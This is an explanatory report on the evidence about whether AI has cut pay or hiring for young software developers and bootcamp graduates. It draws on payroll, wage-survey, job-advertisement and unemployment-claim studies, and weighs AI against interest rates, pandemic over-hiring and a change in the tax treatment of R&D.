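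The number of software developers grew by 10% between 2022 and 2025, so employers did not simply cut their lowest-paid staff. But pay percentiles would move the same way as if they had, provided firms added experienced people and few juniors. Employers may also have raised their lowest salaries or sent low-paid work abroad. The official figures cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The survey would also be slow to reflect a fall in starting salaries, because it covers all developers, most of whom are not new. If one developer in twenty were a new junior and their salaries all fell by 10%, average pay would fall by less than 0.5%. Each year's estimate also pools three years of employer surveys, according to *OEWS Wages*, a guide from California's employment department. The Bureau adjusts the older answers to the current date, but a sudden change in starting salaries could still take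 a few years to show up fully.

### What the Stanford and Federal Reserve studies found

Payroll records give more detail, including each worker's age and whether they are new to a firm. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 to compare occupations in which AI can do or speed up much of the work, such as software development, with less exposed ones. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the more exposed occupations was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Base pay, adjusted for inflation, followed a similar path regardless of workers' age or exposure to AI.

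The Stanford team checked whether changes in the workforce were hiding a fall in pay. When a firm hires fewer young people, those still on its payroll have been there longer on average and tend to earn more. The team therefore looked separately at people who stayed with one employer and at new hires. Among those who stayed, base pay grew more slowly in jobs more exposed to AI, for older workers as well as young ones. Among young new hires, starting pay had no obvious relationship with exposure. All these differences in pay were small compared with a gap of about 20 percentage points in employment.

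The result for new hires is the most relevant to bootcamp graduates, and it suggests that young people who got jobs in exposed occupations did not have to accept unusually low salaries. But separating new hires from existing staff does not show whether firms had become choosier. If a company offered $80,000 in both 2021 and 2025 but got a much better programmer in 2025, pay for a given level of skill had fallen.

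Young software developers were a partial exception to the general pattern. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, pay grew somewhat faster for developers aged 22 to 25 than for older ones, though the difference shrank towards the end of the period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that firms may have cut back mainly on hiring lower-paid engineers, which would raise average pay among the rest. They also suggest that the supply of young engineers may have fallen, which would raise pay and reduce hiring. The first explanation is more convincing because many computing graduates were looking for work.

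In *AI and Coder Employment* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto also found no drop in programmers' wages. They looked at average wages across a group of programming-heavy occupations, after limiting the effect of extreme values, and saw no break in 2022, even though growth in the number of these jobs slowed sharply after ChatGPT's release. They conclude that the main effect was on the number of coders employed rather than their pay. But this was a brief check covering coders of all ages, and they warn that a rising share of older or more experienced workers could have hidden a fall in pay.

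### How offers can hold up while prospects worsen

Employers with many more applicants can hire better ones for the same pay. In *Tech jobs market 2025, part 3*, Orosz (2025) reports figures from Wellfound, a recruitment site with about six million software engineers. Each in-person job drew five times as many applicants as in 2021, and each remote job six times as many. Candidates from well-known universities or companies got up to 20–50 times as many approaches from employers as otherwise similar people. Wellfound's chief executive said this was not new, but it matters more to other candidates when there are fewer jobs.

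A made-up example shows how strongly this can affect an average. Ten graduates could earn $60,000, $65,000 and so on up to $105,000, depending on their ability. In a good year, employers hire the best eight, who earn an average of $87,500. In a bad year, every offer is 5% lower and employers hire only the best five, who earn an average of $90,250. Average pay has risen by 3% even though no graduate earns more. Averaged over all ten graduates, counting those not hired as earning nothing, pay has fallen by 36%, from $70,000 to about $45,000.

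Something like this may have happened at Nashville Software School, where the median starting salary stayed the same while the placement rate collapsed.

Employers are also slow to change what they pay. They often have a set salary range for each kind of job, and a new junior who earns much less than last year's may resent it or leave as soon as the market improves. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give this reluctance as one possible reason pay had moved so little. Inflation makes it easier for a firm to cut a junior's real pay, because it can do so by leaving the salary unchanged. Nashville's $65,000 bought about a tenth less in 2025 than in 2022. Starting pay for Turing graduates also seems to have been roughly flat between the spring of 2021 and the summer of 2023, while prices rose by 14%, but pay for Carnegie Mellon's computer science graduates kept up with inflation.

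AI may also have pushed junior pay both up and down. Brynjolfsson and colleagues draw on work by Autor and Thompson, who argue that a technology's effect on wages depends on which tasks it takes over. If AI does the easy parts of programming, the remaining work needs more expertise, and firms may employ fewer people but pay them more. If it does the difficult parts, more people can do the job and pay may fall. The two effects could roughly cancel out, at least for a while.

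Most of these figures also leave out part of what engineers earn. The Stanford study covers base pay, which excludes bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares. The Bureau's figures exclude overtime and most bonuses, according to WageDex. If a company kept its junior salary at $120,000 but cut the shares it offered from $30,000 to $10,000 a year, total pay would fall by 13%, but a study of base pay would show no change. This probably matters most at large technology companies. A small firm that hires from a bootcamp may offer few shares or none, so it has less to cut before reducing salaries.

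Long job searches can lower pay, as they may have done at Codesmith, where graduates who found work late generally earned less. Stronger candidates may have raised pay there too, but not enough to keep the median from falling.

### Pay per graduate at two Codesmith classes

Both the chance of getting a job and its salary matter to someone deciding whether to take a course. A simple way to combine them is to multiply the placement rate by median pay. For Codesmith's full-time graduates, the result fell from $97,200 per graduate for the class of 2022 (81.0% of $120,000) to about $77,100 for the class of 2023 (70.1% of $110,000).

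| Full-time graduates | Class of 2022 | Class of 2023 | Change | Change after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-field job within 360 days | 81.0% | 70.1% | −10.9 points | |
| Median starting base pay | $120,000 | $110,000 | −8% | −12% |
| Base pay per graduate | $97,200 | $77,100 | −21% | −24% |

Pay per graduate fell by 21%, more than twice as much as the median salary did. The lower placement rate accounts for about three-fifths of that fall and lower salaries for the rest. Consumer prices were on average 4.1% higher in 2023 than in 2022, so in 2022 dollars the second class's median salary was about $105,600 and its pay per graduate about $74,100.

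The calculation counts graduates without an in-field job as earning nothing from technology work, which is reasonable for measuring what the course led to, but most of them presumably had some other income. Novati reports second-hand that Codesmith students typically earned about $70,000 before the course. If everyone without an in-field job returned to that salary, average income would be about $110,500 for the first class and $98,000 for the second, a fall of 11%. The average gain over the old salary would fall by 31%, from $40,500 to about $28,000. These gains do not subtract tuition or the wages lost during the course.

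Both dollar amounts are probably too low because they are medians rather than means, and a few large salaries usually pull the mean up. Using medians affects the percentage change only if the spread of salaries changed between the two classes. The 2023 median is also less reliable because many more salaries were missing from that class's data.

A more serious problem is that the placement rate counts internships and short contracts as lasting jobs. For full-time employment alone, the rate falls from 77.4% to 62%, and pay per graduate, calculated from the same median salaries, falls by 27%. That figure still leaves out the months graduates spent looking for work. The class of 2023 took longer to find jobs, so they must have lost more income in their first year than these annual salaries suggest.

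### Whether the gap between junior and senior pay widened

In the official figures, the lowest-paid software developers did not fall further behind the median. Median pay was 1.79 times pay at the 10th percentile in May 2022 and 1.65 times in May 2025. Among web developers, the same ratio rose slightly in the latest year, from 1.87 to 1.93. Payroll records for young software developers also suggest that the gap in base pay narrowed slightly, at least for part of the period. But the gap also appears to narrow when firms stop hiring their lowest-paid juniors, so neither set of figures shows that a typical beginner's pay gained on a typical senior's.

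Pay at the very top may have risen faster than pay for most other developers. Average pay for software developers rose by 11.4% between 2022 and 2025, more than pay at any percentile in the first table except the 10th. The most likely explanation is that the best-paid tenth, most of whom are presumably experienced, got large raises. Senior engineers also tend to receive more of their pay in shares than junior engineers do, so the gap in total pay could have widened even if the gap in salaries did not.

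The divide was clearer among graduates of Codesmith, a selective bootcamp, who found jobs. Between 2022 and 2023, their base pay fell much more at the 25th percentile than at the median.

Not all experienced engineers did well either. A front-end engineer in California with 25 years' experience still heard from plenty of recruiters, but felt that "expectations are up and salaries are down". An experienced engineer in Britain, however, told Orosz that employers who knew his record were offering to pay "what's necessary" to get him.

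## The Stanford study of payroll records

Pay for young software developers held up after 2022, but fewer of them had jobs. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) reported in slides for a January 2026 conference that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell 20% between late 2022 and September 2025. Their study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, is widely cited as evidence that AI may be reducing entry-level hiring. It groups workers by age and occupation and has no information about bootcamps, so it is only indirect evidence about their graduates.

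### The payroll sample

ADP runs the payrolls of American firms that employ more than 26 million people. In the August 2026 revision of the study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the records of full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the data every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. Following the same firms throughout prevents false jumps in employment when a company joins or leaves ADP. But it also excludes firms that opened or closed during the period, which is probably why employment in the sample grew by 6.3% from November 2022 while all American payrolls grew by 3.1%.

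The sample has more large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers than the economy as a whole, and very few firms with under ten employees. The sample's advantage is its size. The government's monthly household survey includes only 23 to 48 developers aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, and its estimates for single occupations often change by 20% or more from one month to the next.

Job titles are missing for about 30% of the workers. The team fills many of the gaps with the same person's occupation at another date. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 12% with the gaps filled and by 8% without.

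The study divides workers into six age groups: 22–25, 26–30, 31–34, 35–40, 41–49, and 50 and over. It uses age as a proxy for experience, which the records do not include.

### How the study measures AI exposure

The main measure of how much of a job AI can do or speed up comes from Eloundou and colleagues. They had GPT-4 rate the tasks in each occupation and checked its ratings against people's. The Stanford team ranks occupations by this score and splits them into fifths. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and receptionists. The least exposed fifth includes plumbers, cleaners and home health aides.

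These are fifths of occupations, not of workers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports that in November 2022 the most exposed fifth included 38.3% of the people in a similar sample, and the least exposed fifth included 6.4%.

The score reflects what AI could do in a job, whether or not the employer uses it. A programmer at a firm that bans AI tools gets the same exposure score as one at a firm that has bought them for everybody. ADP removes the firms' names, so the researchers cannot add information about which ones have adopted AI.

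### The fall in young workers' employment

The decline is steepest among the youngest software developers. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study monthly, reported large declines among developers aged 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers.

The study's main result covers all exposed occupations. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the more exposed group was therefore about 19% lower than it would have been with the same growth as the other group (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81).

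The 19% shortfall therefore combines an actual fall of 11% in young people's jobs with growth that did not happen. It also depends on the assumption that employment of young developers and accountants would otherwise have grown as fast as that of young cooks, nurses and warehouse workers, and nobody can check that.

The two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI accounted for about 57% of this age group's jobs in November 2022. Declines in those occupations reduced the group's total employment by about 6 percentage points, while growth in other occupations added back about 4. Across all ages, employment grew by 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore find no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

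The table shows how the result varies with age. Each figure is the change in employment between November 2022 and June 2026, in percentage points, compared with the least exposed fifth of occupations. The figures come from a smaller set of firms with records going back to 2018.

| Age | Second most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth | Most exposed fifth, allowing for education |
|---|---|---|---|
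| 22–25 | −14.5 | −17.9 | −9.1 |
| 26–30 | −6.4 | −4.8 | −4.5 |
| 31–34 | −4.5 | −1.4 | −1.5 |
| 35–40 | +0.3 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| 41–49 | +6.5 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| 50 and over | +1.5 | −0.9 | −2.9 |

Outside the youngest group, only the estimates of −6.4 and +6.5 are statistically significant. In the main sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the declines at ages 26 to 30 are somewhat larger (8.7 and 7.4 points), and both are significant.

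### Less hiring, not more departures

Employment in an age group can fall because firms hire fewer people or because more people leave. The team counted the people who joined firms and the people who left over twelve months, and divided each count by the number employed a year earlier. Since 2022 young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and departures have fallen at least as much in the occupations most exposed to AI as in the least exposed. If firms were dismissing young staff because of AI, departures from exposed jobs should have risen. The difference between the two groups of occupations was in hiring, and a lack of hiring is the main kind of displacement that bootcamp graduates face.

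A general hiring slowdown could produce some of the same pattern even if AI had no effect. Developers leave the youngest group when they turn 26, even if they keep their jobs, so firms have to keep hiring to hold the group's size steady. People usually enter occupations exposed to AI at 22 or later, because many of these jobs require a degree, while cleaners and cooks often start younger. If every employer cut hiring by the same proportion, the number of young developers would therefore shrink faster than the number of young cooks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues recognise this problem, and they found a similar divergence in jobs that do not require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where the difference in starting age matters less.

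### Comparing jobs within the same firm

Differences between firms could also distort the results. If companies that employ many programmers had a few bad years while restaurants and hospitals grew, exposed jobs would decline relative to others even if nobody used AI. The study therefore includes a second test that controls for each firm's overall hiring of young workers by comparing people of the same age in different jobs at the same firm in the same month.

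Suppose a bank cuts its young staff by 10% in the least exposed jobs and by 20% in the most exposed. The test attributes the 10% cut common to both groups to the bank's own circumstances. That cut alone would have left 90 of every 100 young workers in the most exposed jobs, but only 80 remained, so the extra fall in those jobs is about 11%.

By June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by about 7% in the most exposed fifth of jobs and about 11% in the second most exposed fifth, relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firms. Both figures are well below the gaps in the simpler comparison, which suggests that differences between firms account for part of those gaps. The test also uses a different mix of firms, since it includes only employers with young workers in several kinds of job. It can't remove the effect of a shock that hits one occupation at every firm, such as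 a general drop in demand for programmers.

Earlier versions of the study took their headline figure from this test. It was 13% with data up to July 2025, and in November 2025 Brynjolfsson and colleagues raised it to 16% with data up to September. The 19% figure is not directly comparable with these two because it comes from the simpler comparison. By that measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and widened by about four points over the next eleven months.

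The within-firm result is now less certain. The team improved how it matches job titles to exposure scores and began filling in missing occupations. Under the August 2025 version's rules for which firms to include, the estimated decline in the most exposed fifth is now less than half its original size and no longer statistically significant. The estimate for the second most exposed fifth barely changed. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say this raises "legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused and whether it holds outside their sample.

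### Where AI use automates work

The study uses the Anthropic Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the chatbot Claude by occupation and type of use, to see whether the way people use AI matters. Asking Claude to fix a script each time it produces an error counts as automation, while asking it to explain a concept or check a database query the user has written counts as complementing the user's work.

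Young workers' employment fell in occupations where a larger share of AI use was automation. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower at ages 22 to 25 and about 4 points lower at 26 to 30, with little or no difference for older workers. Complementary AI use had no clear relationship with young workers' employment but was associated with slightly faster employment growth among workers over 40.

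This is some of the better evidence that AI had an effect, because it is hard to see why high interest rates or remote work would harm young people mainly in jobs where Claude's users hand over whole tasks. But requests to one chatbot are an imperfect guide to how employers use AI, partly because many of the people asking for help with code may be students or hobbyists.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

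Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is better at replacing codified knowledge than tacit knowledge. Codified knowledge, such as the rules of a programming language, is written down and can be taught. People acquire tacit knowledge through practice, for example by learning from several bad launches which shortcuts will cause trouble later. Young workers have had less time to build up tacit knowledge.

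To test the idea, the researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10, separately for codified and tacit knowledge, based on their descriptions. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while older workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge.

The test is weaker than it sounds. The researchers told the model that programming is codified, because people can learn it from documentation, and that solving complex problems is tacit, but a programming job involves both. The result for young workers stops being statistically significant once the team controls for the share of graduates in each occupation, while the result for older workers holds up. So the evidence that experience protects people is stronger than the evidence that textbook knowledge has lost its value.

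If the theory is right, it is bad news for people trained in a few months. A bootcamp can teach JavaScript, a popular library or two and the usual way to connect a web page to a database, all of which are thoroughly documented. That prepares students for routine programming, which means writing code to someone else's specification. In their first few jobs, they would normally learn to decide what to build and to work out why a large system keeps failing. An employer that uses AI for the routine work has less reason to offer the first of those jobs. Computing graduates would face the same problem, though they have spent years longer on theory and practice.

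Career changers have tacit knowledge from their previous work. A former nurse who writes hospital software knows things about wards that a 22-year-old with a computing degree doesn't. Nashville Software School's founder thought this kind of background helped his data graduates. The study does not test whether experience in one occupation protects someone who moves to another.

Experiments also suggest that AI could help beginners. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a research review by another Stanford institute, describes a trial in which programmers finished tasks 56% faster with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code. Less experienced programmers gained the most. Firms might therefore get useful work from people with only a short training, but they might also decide they need fewer of them. A trial of individual tasks can't show which effect is larger.

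### Limits of the evidence

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a pattern that AI may have caused. They say they have not estimated the effect of AI, and they give several reasons for caution.

Adjusting for education changes the result most. Graduates make up no more than 35% of any occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI, so the study is partly comparing graduates' jobs with other jobs. Allowing for the share of graduates cuts the gap for the youngest workers in the most exposed fifth from 17.9 points to 9.1. In the main sample, the gap falls from 19.3 points to 5.9, which could be due to chance. Graduates' jobs may rely more on documented knowledge, which AI handles well, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's real effect. Or those jobs may have suffered for another reason, such as the disruption of schools and universities during the pandemic, in which case the smaller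 figure is closer to the truth.

Some of the trend also began before ChatGPT. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI had been falling relative to the least exposed jobs since mid-2020, after a pandemic boom. Economists disagree about how much of the later fall AI caused and how much interest rates did.

The gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young people's employment grew by 2.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the payroll data over the same period was 13.2 points. But the two sources nearly agree about professional, information and financial services, where many software developers work. The gap there was 21 points in the survey and 23 in the payroll data. Most of the disagreement comes from education,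 health and public administration, and some of that reflects a change in how the Census Bureau weights its survey.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) used the monthly household survey and found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026, compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. This does not contradict the Stanford result, because the survey figures cover graduates in every subject, and someone who wanted to be a developer but now works in a shop counts as employed.

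In one of the study's strongest checks, leaving out all computer occupations hardly changes the gap for young workers, which falls from 19.3 points to 19.0. A slump in tech hiring can't explain the general pattern, then, but it could still explain much of the 20% fall among young software developers, because this check leaves them out.

### Career changers in their thirties

Bootcamp students were 31 on average in Course Report's 2019 survey, so many graduates belong to age groups in which the study finds little or no decline. These graduates may still have fared badly, because a 31-year-old in her first programming job is counted with people her age who have been developers for nine years, and the experienced developers probably far outnumber the beginners.

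Suppose a set of firms employs 1,000 developers in their early thirties, 100 of them in their first software job. If the number of newcomers halves to 50 while the number of experienced developers grows by 8%, from 900 to 972, total employment in the age group still rises by 2%, to 1,022.

The decline among developers also extends beyond the youngest group. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab finds faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34 in exposed occupations. The payroll data cannot show whether career changers account for any of these declines.

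Whether the result applies to older bootcamp graduates depends on why young workers did badly. If employers were avoiding inexperience, a newcomer of 31 would have about as much trouble as one of 23, though her earlier career might help. If the cause was specific to people who were at school or university during the pandemic, she would be mostly unaffected. The fall in placements at Nashville and Codesmith, whose students had mostly worked before, supports the first explanation. It doesn't show that AI made employers avoid beginners, since a shortage of jobs and a surplus of experienced applicants would have had the same effect.

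Another reason for caution is that the 20% decline implies a smaller fall in hiring than the drop in bootcamp placement rates would suggest. If all young developers started work at 22 and left the youngest age group at 26, three of its four year groups would have been hired in the first three years of the downturn. Each would have to be about 27% smaller to reduce the total by 20%. If developers typically started at 24, the whole group would have turned over, and a 20% fall in hiring would be enough. Placement rates at Nashville and Codesmith's six-month rate fell by about half. Longer searches explain some of the difference, but bootcamp graduates may also have lost more ground than young developers in general, most of whom presumably have degrees.

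The sample may also miss some of the employers that matter most to bootcamp graduates. It includes few very small firms and no start-ups founded after January 2021. The main results exclude part-time and temporary jobs, though including them makes little difference.

The regional figures do not closely match the bootcamp results. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth fell by 21% in the West but by only 7% in the South, which includes Tennessee, yet Nashville's placement rate nearly halved. One city can easily differ from its region, but competition from laid-off engineers and the school's large classes probably explain more of that fall than the regional trend in exposed jobs does.

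## Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

US job postings in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked at least seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so ChatGPT did not start the fall in demand for programmers. It may have deepened or prolonged the fall. In two studies that compare jobs within the same firm, most of the extra decline among young workers came in 2024 or later. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom more likely caused the early losses, including the first big drop in bootcamp placements.

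### Job advertisements peaked in spring 2022

In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Iscenko and Curto Millet analysed more than 238 million American job advertisements that Lightcast collected between September 2019 and August 2025. They ranked occupations by the same AI exposure scores as the Stanford payroll study. Advertisements for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The two economists think the most plausible cause is the Federal Reserve's interest rate increases, which began that March. Both work for Google, which sells AI products and so has an interest in the answer.

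They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. Almost half of the fall that the Stanford team found among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI had only begun letting other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software that March, and it released its version for large firms, with assurances about security, in late August. In the last quarter of 2023, fewer than 10% of businesses with at least 250 employees planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

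This is a good argument against mass replacement of junior staff in early 2023, but AI could have had smaller effects sooner. Programmers could use ChatGPT from its first day without waiting for their employers to adopt it, and a manager who expected AI to improve could leave a junior post empty. The survey also covers all industries, and software firms presumably adopted AI earlier than most.

A hiring freeze that applies to all ages can also look like one aimed at young workers, as the Stanford team acknowledges. Iscenko and Curto Millet give the example of an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. Employment at ages 22 to 25 falls by 25%, while older age groups stay the same size.

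If AI were replacing beginners in particular, advertisements for junior jobs should have fallen further than those for senior jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that the two fell roughly in parallel in the occupations most exposed to AI, and that junior advertisements levelled off sooner.

The New York Fed's *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026) reports similar results, also from Lightcast data. Its economists compared advertisements in occupations more and less exposed to AI in each quarter from 2018 to 2025, using a measure from the AI company Anthropic that gives higher scores to tasks people already hand over to AI. The gap began to open before 2022, and its trend did not clearly change after ChatGPT's release. It stopped growing after 2023, although gradual replacement by AI should have kept widening it. The economists also found no clear divergence between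 junior and senior advertisements, and concluded that AI may be contributing to the hiring slowdown but is "not the main driver".

Job advertisements are weaker evidence of who was hired, because experienced engineers sometimes took junior jobs. Lightcast also has to infer a job's level from its title and description. Iscenko and Curto Millet cite LinkedIn figures suggesting that beginners did fare somewhat worse than others. In July 2025, entry-level hiring was 23% below its pre-pandemic level, while overall hiring was down 18%.

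### Unemployment claims and graduates' first jobs

Official records of unemployment claims also show a change before ChatGPT. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used them to estimate the chance that a worker in a given occupation and state was claiming unemployment insurance each month. That chance is usually 20–80% lower in occupations highly exposed to AI than in less exposed ones such as construction. This gap shrank sharply from early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters of 2023 and 2024.

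Risk rose most for workers in computing and mathematics. It began rising before ChatGPT's release and levelled off afterwards. California and Washington, where many large technology companies are based, were among the few states where the risk for these workers rose after the release. AI could have contributed to the rise in those two states, but so could the layoffs at those companies.

Part of the national rise was a return to normal, since claims were unusually low in early 2022 and the later risk was comparable to its level before the pandemic. The records also contain little information about bootcamp graduates, because states classify claimants by their most recent occupation. A former waiter who finished a coding course but never got a programming job would count as an unemployed waiter, assuming he was eligible to claim.

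Frank and colleagues also examined about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles of college graduates. In every class from 2013 to 2020, graduates who found work within the first few months were especially likely to enter highly exposed jobs. This tendency was weaker in the classes of 2021 to 2023, and in the 2021 and 2022 classes it began to weaken months before ChatGPT was released.

Job searches lengthened later. Graduates whose first job was highly exposed to AI used to find work faster than their classmates, but in the classes of 2023 and 2024 they took longer. Searches for high-paying jobs also lengthened, which suggests a broader slowdown, but AI could still be a cause because the most exposed jobs are mostly well paid.

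### Sweden's seven-month gap

Sweden's central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues (2026), in *Same Storm, Different Boats*, used that gap to test which event the fall in advertisements followed. They had 4.6 million advertisements from the country's largest recruitment site, from January 2020 to February 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, which includes software developers, with the rest:

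ln(advertisements) = occupation effect + month effect + β₁ × (exposed, from April 2022) + β₂ × (exposed, from December 2022)

The month effect removes changes common to all occupations. β₁ measures the extra fall in exposed occupations after the rate rise, and β₂ measures any further fall after ChatGPT. The estimates were −0.127 for β₁ and −0.062 for β₂, which the table converts to percentages. The employment figures come from registers of everyone employed in Sweden and compare jobs within the same employer.

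| Sweden's most exposed occupations | Change relative to less exposed occupations |
|---|---|
| Advertisements, from April 2022 | −12% |
| Advertisements, further change from December 2022 | −6% (not statistically significant) |
| The same further change, jobs people can do remotely | −0.5% (not statistically significant) |
| The same further change, jobs people cannot do remotely | −21% |
| Employment at ages 22–25, first half of 2025 | −5.5% |
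| Employment at ages 26–30, first half of 2025 | −4.9% |
| Employment over age 50, first half of 2025 | +1.3% |

Most programmers can work remotely, so the job advertisements provide no evidence that ChatGPT reduced demand for them in Sweden. But when the researchers measured exposure to AI with the scores from the Stanford study, more of the fall came after ChatGPT's release.

The interest-rate explanation also has a weakness. Lodefalk and colleagues found almost no correlation between an occupation's AI exposure and its sensitivity to monetary policy, so it is unclear why a rate rise should have hit exposed occupations harder. Anything else that changed in spring 2022, such as the end of the pandemic boom, would produce the same β₁.

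The employment registers show a different pattern from the advertisements. Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI changed little through 2023 and then fell quickly in 2024 and 2025. Lodefalk and colleagues think AI is changing whom employers hire rather than how many people they hire. Their evidence is indirect because they don't know which employers use AI. Employment trends in more and less exposed jobs also differed before 2022. They cite a Finnish study that used the same method and found no effect.

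The Swedish decline is nearly as large at ages 26 to 30 as at 22 to 25, which makes the result more relevant to career changers than most of the American evidence. However, the registers do not separate newcomers from experienced staff.

### Higher interest rates

A junior programmer costs money now and becomes productive later, so firms have less reason to hire one when interest rates rise. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 on training a beginner and gets $55,000 back two years later. At an interest rate of 2%, that future income is worth about $52,900 today, so the firm gains. At 7% it is worth about $48,000, and the firm loses. A start-up that depends on investors' money may have to stop hiring altogether when investors become cautious.

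The Pragmatic Engineer considers the end of near-zero interest rates a root cause of the decline in software hiring. Iscenko and Curto Millet regard information, finance, and professional and technical services as especially sensitive to borrowing costs. They report that these industries employ about 38% of workers in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. Advertisements for exposed jobs also fell more than others in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

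The Stanford team's February reply, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), found that jobs more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. When the team accounted for each occupation's sensitivity in their August revision, the gap for the youngest workers narrowed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points.

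Both sides draw on a 2020 study by Zens and colleagues. The Google economists cite its finding that higher interest rates do more harm to workers whose tasks are easy to automate, though in 2020 that could not have meant tasks ChatGPT can do. The Stanford team uses its estimates of how strongly employment in each occupation responds to rates. Those estimates predate 2020, mainly reflect effects on goods-producing industries, and do not separate young workers from older ones, so they may miss much of what happened to software firms that had relied on cheap funding.

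The Stanford reply is fairly convincing about AI-exposed jobs in general, many of which are outside the technology industry, but less so about programmers. The team itself attributes the steep fall among young developers to "various factors".

### The end of pandemic over-hiring

Companies that had hired too many programmers during the pandemic could correct this cheaply by hiring fewer beginners. When they also laid people off, experienced engineers began competing for the remaining junior jobs. Higher interest rates probably made companies cut back sooner, so the effects of overhiring and interest rates are hard to separate.

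In the Stanford data, a little under half of the decline appears to have been a return to normal. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It then fell by about 30 points, returning to roughly its 2018–19 level by November 2022 and dropping about 17 points below that level since.

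If hiring had simply returned to normal, the decline would have ended in late 2022. But firms that hired too many juniors in 2021 may need fewer than usual for several years, until some of those juniors leave or are promoted. Over-hiring was probably greater in software than in most occupations exposed to AI, because software job ads had more than doubled. Still, it becomes a less plausible explanation for weak junior hiring each year.

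### The tax rule for software development

American companies used to deduct research and development costs, including programmers' pay, from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. A 2017 law changed Section 174 of the tax code so that, from 2022, they had to spread the deduction for domestic work over six tax years, with 10% in the first, 20% in each of the next four and 10% in the last.

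The Pragmatic Engineer gives the example of a company that earns $1 million and spends it all on engineers. It makes no profit, but it can deduct only $100,000 in the first year, so it owes 21% corporate tax on the other $900,000, or $189,000. A small firm without that much cash might have to borrow it or lay off an engineer. If its income and payroll stay the same, the bill falls by $42,000 a year as earlier deductions accumulate, and reaches zero in the sixth year. The rule therefore did the most harm at the start, and to growing firms with little cash.

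*The Consequences of Limiting the Tax Deductibility of R&D* (Cowx, Lester and Nessa, 2025) measured how the limit affected public companies. It compared firms whose financial year ended in December 2022, the first firms subject to the rule, with firms whose year had ended one to three months earlier. Research spending fell by 4.5% on average, and by 11.6% at the most research-intensive companies. Firms short of cash cut more, while others protected their research by buying back fewer shares and investing less in equipment. *Bad breaks* (Cowx and colleagues, 2025) found that companies also reduced the number of R&D employees.

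These effects are substantial but too small to explain the collapse in software hiring. Quartz called the rule a "hidden accelerant" of the layoffs, in which more than half a million tech workers had lost their jobs since the start of 2023. In a forecast for an industry coalition, EY (2019) expected the rule to eliminate 23,400 research jobs of all kinds in its first five years. That is less than 5% of the layoffs, though jobs eliminated and workers laid off are only roughly comparable.

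The tax rule also doesn't quite fit the timing of the decline. Many executives expected Congress to repeal it before it took effect, so they had little reason to stop hiring in spring 2022. Tax bills better explain cuts in 2023. Sweden's job advertisements also fell in 2022, and an American tax rule doesn't explain that decline.

Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research costs in July 2025. According to Morgan Lewis' *New Section 174A Restores Domestic R&E Deductibility* (2025), companies can also deduct the rest of their earlier costs over one or two years, and small businesses can apply the new rule back to 2022. Indeed's index of software job advertisements hit its low seven weeks before the law passed. The change may have helped the recovery since then, but senior roles account for most of the increase, so beginners have gained little.

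### Remote work

Remote work could reduce junior hiring because experienced staff find it harder to train someone they rarely see. An employer whose programmers all work from home may also decide to hire cheaper ones abroad. Remote work spread in 2020, which fits reports that beginners were struggling even during the boom. However, remote work cannot explain why programmer hiring overall fell two years later.

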